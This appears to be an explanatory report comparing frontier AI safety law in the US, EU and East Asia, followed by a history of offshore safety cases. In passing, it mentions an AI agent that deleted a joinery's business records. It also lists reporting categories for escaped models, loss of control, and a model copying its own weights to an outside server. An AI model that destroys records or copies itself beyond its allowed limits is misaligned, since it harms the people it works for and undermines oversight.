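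New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's period can also start earlier. California's runs from the discovery of an incident, but New York's can start as soon as the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer therefore cannot postpone its New York report by prolonging its investigation.

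New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers. The office can make rules, and can consider requiring further reports or publications without a new statute. From 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, so the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

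### A standard that developers write for themselves

All three statutes are what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. They improve on the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. But each developer still largely decides what the law will require of it.

If a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without that testing. A competitor whose framework promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate can release a model that no outsider has tested and still comply. Lawyers at every large developer therefore have a reason to take firm promises out of the framework.

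Some parts of the statutes do discourage weak frameworks. A company can't leave out a required topic, and if it weakens a commitment it must publish its reasons, which journalists and rivals will read. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, words that California's version lacks. These requirements may keep a well-known developer from gutting its framework, but they will do less to restrain a company that cares little about its reputation for safety.

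California's legislators defended this approach in the findings that open SB 53. They wrote that AI changes quickly and that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A statute could make those promises binding without writing today's safety techniques into law, and would also produce evidence for later rules. Each year, starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents, and another state department must advise on whether the Act's definitions still fit the technology.

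There was also a political reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. After the veto of SB 1047, the likely alternative to SB 53 was no law on frontier AI.

The main criticism of the three laws is that none requires a particular level of safety. A developer could accurately record a serious danger and still release the model if its own framework allowed this, as it could under management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. According to SB 53's findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections don't require such care. An injured person could still sue for negligence, because each statute leaves existing legal duties in place.

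The need for flexibility is a good argument against a fixed list of safeguards, but it doesn't fully answer this criticism. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was flexible too, as is the British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The argument about evidence is better, since officials can't write sensible rules about incidents they never hear of. But the legislature weakened that argument by limiting most reports to cases where someone has already been harmed. Regulators would learn a great deal from reports of stolen weights and escaped models, but developers often don't have to report either.

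### The federal government and state law

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI regulation. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's decision to cover only models with some connection to the state may help the RAISE Act survive such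 a challenge.

The federal government's own safety measures have mostly been voluntary. In June 2026 it introduced an arrangement, based on an executive order, to review new frontier models before release. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, described the arrangement as voluntary, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no law.

Pritzker blamed this inaction for the spread of state laws. As he signed the Illinois Act, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

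The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted it to override less state law and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

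Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the state laws, including the published framework and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Unlike those laws, it would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody had been killed or injured. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than the states' because it covers only transparency reports, and only inaccuracies that the developer knew about.

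The bill also sorts developers partly by how much they spend on AI. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years. This definition would cover a company that spends heavily on powerful models but sells very little, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss. Large developers would need an annual audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

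These verifiers would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws have no equivalent, but this standard is looser than Britain's ALARP standard. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $100 billion, its expected catastrophic harm is $50 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that harm. The model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without the safeguard, but ALARP would require the company to add it, because spending $1 billion to avoid $25 billion of harm is not disproportionate.

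If a company fell short of the standard, the verifier would recommend corrections and the company would have to explain in writing how it planned to respond, but the bill would not fine it for the shortfall alone. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model only in the case of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

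In exchange, the states would lose much of their power over frontier developers. The bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting children. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

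Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that companies build models in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a strong reason to create federal duties but a weaker one to cancel the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that California, New York and Illinois have already in effect created a national standard, because nationwide developers must comply with all three. The remaining conflicts are small; for example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Overriding the states would do the public little harm if the federal duties were stricter and officials enforced them, but much more if Congress passed a weak law or the Commerce Department neglected to enforce it.

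Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft bill in September 2026. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care would restore at the federal level part of what California gave up after the veto of SB 1047.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without first going to court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety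 backlash* (2026). The draft too would override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois statutes take effect.

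## What must AI providers do under European and East Asian law?

The European Union regulates ordinary AI products as well as frontier models, and its fines can be far larger than those under US state laws. Its AI Act covers any developer, or "provider", that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

The Act has two sets of safety duties. One applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. The other applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which include the models that American statutes call frontier models. The agent that deleted the joinery's records would probably not be a high-risk system, because the Act does not list bookkeeping as a high-risk use, but the language model inside it could still be a model with systemic risk.

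### High-risk systems

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, or safety components of such products. Stand-alone systems can also be high-risk because of their purpose, and Annex III of the Act lists these in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

A system falls outside the second category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this registration requirement, but the Parliament and Council refused.

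The central duty is to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, divides the work into four steps, which a company selling software that ranks job applicants might carry out as follows:

1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the software as intended. It might find that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children.
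2. It estimates how serious the risks are, including under foreseeable misuse. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.
3. It looks for further risks in data from customers' actual use. These might show that the software ranks people with foreign qualifications too low.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks it has identified, and repeats the process as the software and its uses change.

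The company must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, "in as far as technically feasible", so it can't simply warn recruiters about a bias it could have fixed. It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and gives its customers information and, where appropriate, training.

A company could argue under Article 9 that a precaution was too expensive, because the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. The phrase "technically feasible" still sounds stricter than the British test of what is reasonably practicable, because it doesn't refer to cost. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the provider judges first and a regulator may later disagree.

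The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. The recruitment company might limit how much its rankings of equally qualified men and women may differ. The Act requires the threshold to suit the system's purpose but doesn't specify a number.

The other duties support this cycle. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them as they now stand:

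| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Data | Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; look for harmful biases and correct them |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance before release, and keep it for 10 years; build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months |
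| Human oversight | Design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| Accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
| Quality management | Maintain written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and corrections, and assign responsibility for them to named roles |

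The provider uses the logs to find problems after release and the instructions to inform deployers of the remaining risks. The oversight duty also addresses "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The recruitment company would need to help recruiters notice this tendency in themselves, though the Act can't ensure that a recruiter with 400 applications to read will disagree with the software.

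Before release, the system must go through a "conformity assessment", which checks it against these requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems carry out the assessment themselves. They then sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys. If a provider later has reason to think its system doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

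### How a standard creates a presumption

An engineer can't build software to an "appropriate" level of accuracy without knowing what "appropriate" means. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that EU product law has dealt with this problem since 1985 by putting essential requirements in legislation and leaving the technical details to harmonised standards.

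The European Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to write a standard, which their committee of experts drafts. The Commission then checks the draft against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the company does not comply. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove by other means that it complies.

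The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data and human oversight, but by October 2026 only the one on quality management, EN 18286, was in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have a compliant quality management system, but it must still prove that its data and accuracy are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's.

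This arrangement gives the committee considerable power. If it writes a lax standard on risk management and the Commission accepts it, a regulator will struggle to show that a company following the standard has done too little. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, governs many claims by people injured by a product.

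### The postponed deadlines

The standards organisations missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last revised in October 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them.

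| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Industry argued that companies could not prepare to meet standards that were still unfinished. Without standards, a company might pay for one compliance programme in 2026 and have to replace it a year later. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Legislators accepted both arguments in the amending regulation. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the high-risk list, welcomed the delay. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, attributes some of the trouble to disputes among the standards experts over working methods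 and participation.

Critics replied that companies were already using these systems to decide who got jobs, loans and school places, and that the delay left the people affected without the Act's protection. In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital amendments, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights.

The protection may arrive much later than the new dates suggest. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same system without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could remain exempt from the high-risk duties for years. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption for earlier systems was part of the original Act, but the postponement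 gives companies 16 more months to use it.

Industry had a good argument for postponing the duties on accuracy and robustness, which are hard to measure without agreed methods, but a weaker one for postponing the duties to keep logs, write instructions or give a supervisor a way to stop the system. Companies could have started on those simpler duties in August 2026, and legislators could have postponed only the duties that depended on missing standards.

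Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general-purpose image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These safeguards must work reliably and keep up with the state of the art, so forbidding such images in the terms of service is not enough.

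### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are equivalent. Unlike the state laws, the Act has no revenue threshold.

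Systemic risk is also broader than "catastrophic risk" in California. It covers significant harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Unlike in California, the harm doesn't have to occur in a single incident, so injuries from many separate chatbot conversations might count.

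*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives the provider of such a model four further duties. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
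- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though the Act exempts research and testing before release. They leave much undefined, including what counts as adequate mitigation. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and providers rely on a voluntary code for now.

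### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out steps for complying with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only that chapter and Meta refused to sign. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

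A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, in which it explains how it will assess and control systemic risks throughout a model's life. It must give the AI Office a largely unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year. The signatory must also set out in the framework who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The signatory must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power to do their jobs.

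The company then identifies each model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the model could lead to harm.

A company whose model is unusually good at biology would next analyse whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The Code requires the company to gather evidence from outside the model, such as research on past attacks, to test the model, and then to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the company fails to find a suitable one or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe.

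The company compares the results with acceptance criteria from its framework. These criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, which work as capability thresholds. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

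If the biology model fails this test, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its answers, or give access only to vetted laboratories. It must then assess the risk again. The company must also secure the model's weights against outsiders and its own staff until it publishes or deletes them.

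Before releasing the model, the company normally sends the AI Office a Model Report, but it doesn't need the office's approval. The report describes the model and the tests, explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, and identifies what would make that reasoning fail. California requires companies to publish their frameworks and reports, whereas the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore receive less detail than the Californian public, even though the AI Office receives more than California's regulator.

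After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Days after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

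A signatory must report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. California doesn't require this, which is the largest gap in its reporting rules. A signatory must also report if a model copies its own weights to an outside server. It has ten days to report a death, which is a long time given that New York will allow 72 hours for any critical safety incident.

The Code is much more specific than the American statutes about how to decide whether a model is safe enough, but each company still chooses its own acceptance criteria. The Code makes it harder to choose lenient criteria, because the company has to justify them to a regulator that can see what its competitors chose. A group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act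 Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission doesn't have to disprove compliance. The amending regulation describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited".

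### The Commission's powers and fines

The Commission could not fine general-purpose model providers during the first year of their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

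Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. It can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could have to pay €600 million. The same company would face at most $1 million per violation in California.

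National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, and each country sets its own penalties within the EU AI Act's limits, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains. Providers that breach their duties for high-risk systems will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The limit is €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI, including those covered by the new ban on non-consensual sexual images. Smaller companies face lower limits.

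The 2026 amendments moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. National authorities remain in charge in some sectors, such as banking and policing.

### China, South Korea and Japan

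China requires checks before many generative AI services reach the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. The authorities interpret these criteria broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The procedure is officially a filing but works much like a licence, because officials can test the service and keep it off the market until they are satisfied.

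China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for these assessments in 2024, including numerical targets of a kind that the European and American laws lack. A provider must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer.

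Those numbers mostly measure whether answers contain forbidden content. The requirements list 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and threats to "core socialist values". A model could pass by refusing to discuss political protests and still help with a cyberattack that the test questions didn't cover. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance. The Interim Measures also exempt services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a dangerous model used only inside the company.

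South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. Article 32 requires developers of systems above a training compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, as the American states do.

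The Korean Act also has a category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring, lending and nuclear power. Companies supplying such systems need a risk management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is very little for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

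Japan relies almost entirely on cooperation. Its 2025 Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies tells businesses to cooperate with government AI policy. Article 16 allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. The Act sets no fines, requires no safety tests and gives the government no power to stop a release. Officials can criticise a company publicly, which may influence a firm that depends on Japanese customers, but ignoring their advice doesn't breach a safety duty under the Act. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and product safety, still apply to AI.

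### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and accountability, within their own fields. The medicines regulator therefore oversees AI in medical devices, and the Health and Safety Executive oversees it in factories. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but it has not enacted such a law. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only when developers agree to give it access.

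British law still imposes some strict duties on companies that use AI. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. A factory owner who let an AI system control a dangerous machine would have to meet that test, just as they would with any other control system. It is much less certain that the duty extends to a developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon.

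Parliament has been more specific about self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver's safety, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

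## How do safety cases work in other hazardous industries?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and the railways usually need one before they can enter service. The company has to explain why its test results show that the system is safe enough, so the results alone aren't a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the company persuades them otherwise.

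### From reactors to oil platforms

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, which governs reactor licensing.

In offshore oil, by contrast, inspectors enforced one rigid set of regulations on every installation in the British North Sea, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). On 6 July 1988, oil and gas escaped on Piper Alpha, a large platform run by the American company Occidental. The explosions and fire that followed killed 167 men and destroyed the platform.

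Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. Department of Energy inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time just weeks before the fire. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" because they had missed several obvious deficiencies. The department had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance, but Cullen also doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. The government told Parliament that the inspections had found some faults and that Occidental had been prosecuted successfully, but that the system paid too little attention to the company's management, as recorded in Hansard (1990).

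Occidental's managers had rejected undersea isolation valves and structural fireproofing as impractical. They relied instead on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water deluge system, and the initial explosion wrecked both. According to Energy Voice, Cullen later said the managers had never systematically identified and assessed the hazards, and called this "a dangerously superficial approach". A company can obey every rule about its firefighting equipment without considering what would happen if an explosion destroyed it.

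The industry was also too varied for uniform rules. Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case regime at HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that offshore installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and that even similar platforms usually differ in design and equipment.

Cullen's central recommendation, out of 106, was that the operator of every installation should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. He also wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well. He didn't want to abolish specific rules, and separate regulations still cover matters such as fire, explosion and evacuation. The government made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters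 without an accepted safety case.

### Building the argument

Suppose a factory heats a solvent in a steel pressure vessel. Its engineers begin the safety case by describing the vessel and its setting. The vessel normally works at 2 bar, can safely withstand 4 bar, and stands in a building where six people work.

The engineers then look for hazards, with help from the people who operate and repair the vessel. They find three serious ones: the pressure could rise too high, corrosion could thin the wall, and solvent could leak and catch fire. They state the main claim they need to prove, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. They also record any assumption that would undermine the argument if it were false.

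Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A claim in GSN is a "goal", and a "strategy" explains how the engineers have divided it. A "solution" is a piece of evidence. Each kind of element has its own shape in a diagram, but an indented list can show the same structure:

- Goal 1: The vessel is acceptably safe to operate at up to 2 bar.
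  - Context: Six people work in the building. "Acceptably safe" means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - Strategy: Show that the factory has found every serious hazard and controls each one.
    - Goal 2: The factory has found every serious hazard.
      - Solution: the record of a hazard study by engineers, operators and maintenance staff
    - Goal 3: The pressure will exceed 4 bar no more than once in 1,000 years.
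      - Solution: records showing that the heater control fails about once in 10 years
      - Solution: tests in which the relief valve failed to open 1 time in 100
      - Solution: a calculation showing that the open valve releases pressure faster than the heater can raise it
      - Assumption: The valve stays clean between its yearly services.
    - Goal 4: Corrosion will not weaken the wall enough to burst it.
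      - Solution: yearly measurements of the wall's thickness
    - Goal 5: Leaking solvent is very unlikely to catch fire.
      - Solution: tests of the gas detectors, and a survey for sparks and hot surfaces near the vessel

The pressure becomes dangerous only if the heater control and the relief valve both fail, so the engineers multiply the two figures:

1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 a year

A maintenance worker who reads the argument might object to the assumption under Goal 3, because the solvent leaves a residue that clogs valves within months. If a clogged valve fails to open 1 time in 5, the answer becomes:

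1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50 a year

The danger is then 20 times more likely than the engineers thought. A second valve of the same kind might not help much, since the residue could clog both. The factory could clean the valve every month, or install a disc that bursts at a set pressure, and then revise the argument.

The engineers also have to keep the safety case up to date for as long as the factory uses the vessel. If the factory switches to a solvent that gives off gas when heated, the pressure may rise faster than the valve can release it. The engineers would need to redo the pressure calculation before the switch, even though nobody has altered the vessel.

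### Acceptance and later changes

An offshore operator submits its safety case to the regulator, which is now a partnership between HSE and the government's environmental regulator for offshore oil. The regulator's specialists look for gaps in the argument and can refuse to accept the safety case. By the end of March 1995, HSE had issued 13 notes about problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. One operator replaced six mooring lines as a result. Another, which had failed to show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and took the rig off the British market.

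Acceptance doesn't make the regulator responsible for the installation's safety. The operator must still control the risks it creates, and HSE's inspectors visit to check that the operator is doing what its safety case describes. HSE can order improvements or prosecute under general workplace safety law if the operator falls short.

Before an operator significantly changes its installation or procedures, it must revise its safety case and have the regulator accept the revision. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets an AI developer rewrite its safety framework without anyone's approval.

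The original regulations also required a new safety case every three years. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) explains that the 2005 regulations replaced these with a single case for the installation's whole life, which the operator must review thoroughly at least every five years. This cut the number of submissions over a typical 25-year life from about 16 to 6, so HSE could spend less time assessing documents and more time inspecting installations.

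### American aircraft certification

The FAA publishes detailed standards for aircraft, and a manufacturer must show that its design meets each one that applies. The FAA is largely responsible for making sure that meeting the standards is enough to make an aircraft safe. An offshore operator also bears the burden of proof, but it must show that its own installation is safe enough, which means looking for hazards that no rule mentions.

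Like other prescribed rules, detailed standards make compliance easier to check but may not cover a new kind of danger. The FAA can write special conditions for a novel design, but someone has to notice that the design needs them.

The two approaches overlap in practice. The FAA also sets numerical targets for the worst failures, and British offshore operators must follow specific rules as well as write safety cases.

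Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, compared safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme, which relies on prescriptive rules. Wilkinson replied that a single organisation runs only a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run many different offshore installations. This difference is a good reason for offshore regulators to use safety cases, but it isn't evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

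### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the risk before and after planned improvements at 13 selected installations whose safety cases contained enough data. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

These were predictions based on estimates from operators and their contractors, and some of the improvements were still only planned. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce, and HSE had not formally tested whether they were typical. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were modifying them partly for commercial reasons. HSE had no comparison group of similar installations without safety cases, so it could not tell how much of the reduction the regulations had caused.

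Researchers at Aberdeen University also surveyed 21 companies for HSE. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. These influences are hard to separate, because the report had recommended safety cases and some companies probably acted before the law required them to.

The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers. Of these, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases. Workers can also feel confident about a platform that isn't safe.

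HSE estimated that complying had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Before the regulations took full effect, its economists had predicted benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents. By 1995, companies could quantify only a small part of these benefits.

Later evidence relies heavily on opinion. Burger's (2019) *Post Implementation Review* of the current offshore regulations used surveys, workshops and interviews with operators, workers' safety representatives and HSE inspectors. Most respondents considered safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards. They know the industry well, but many have worked within this system for years and may be inclined to defend it.

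Disasters are too rare for accident statistics to settle whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose a country has one disaster like Piper Alpha every 25 years on average. Even if a new safety case law had no effect, the country would have about a 37% chance of going the next 25 years without one. Minor injuries are more common but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

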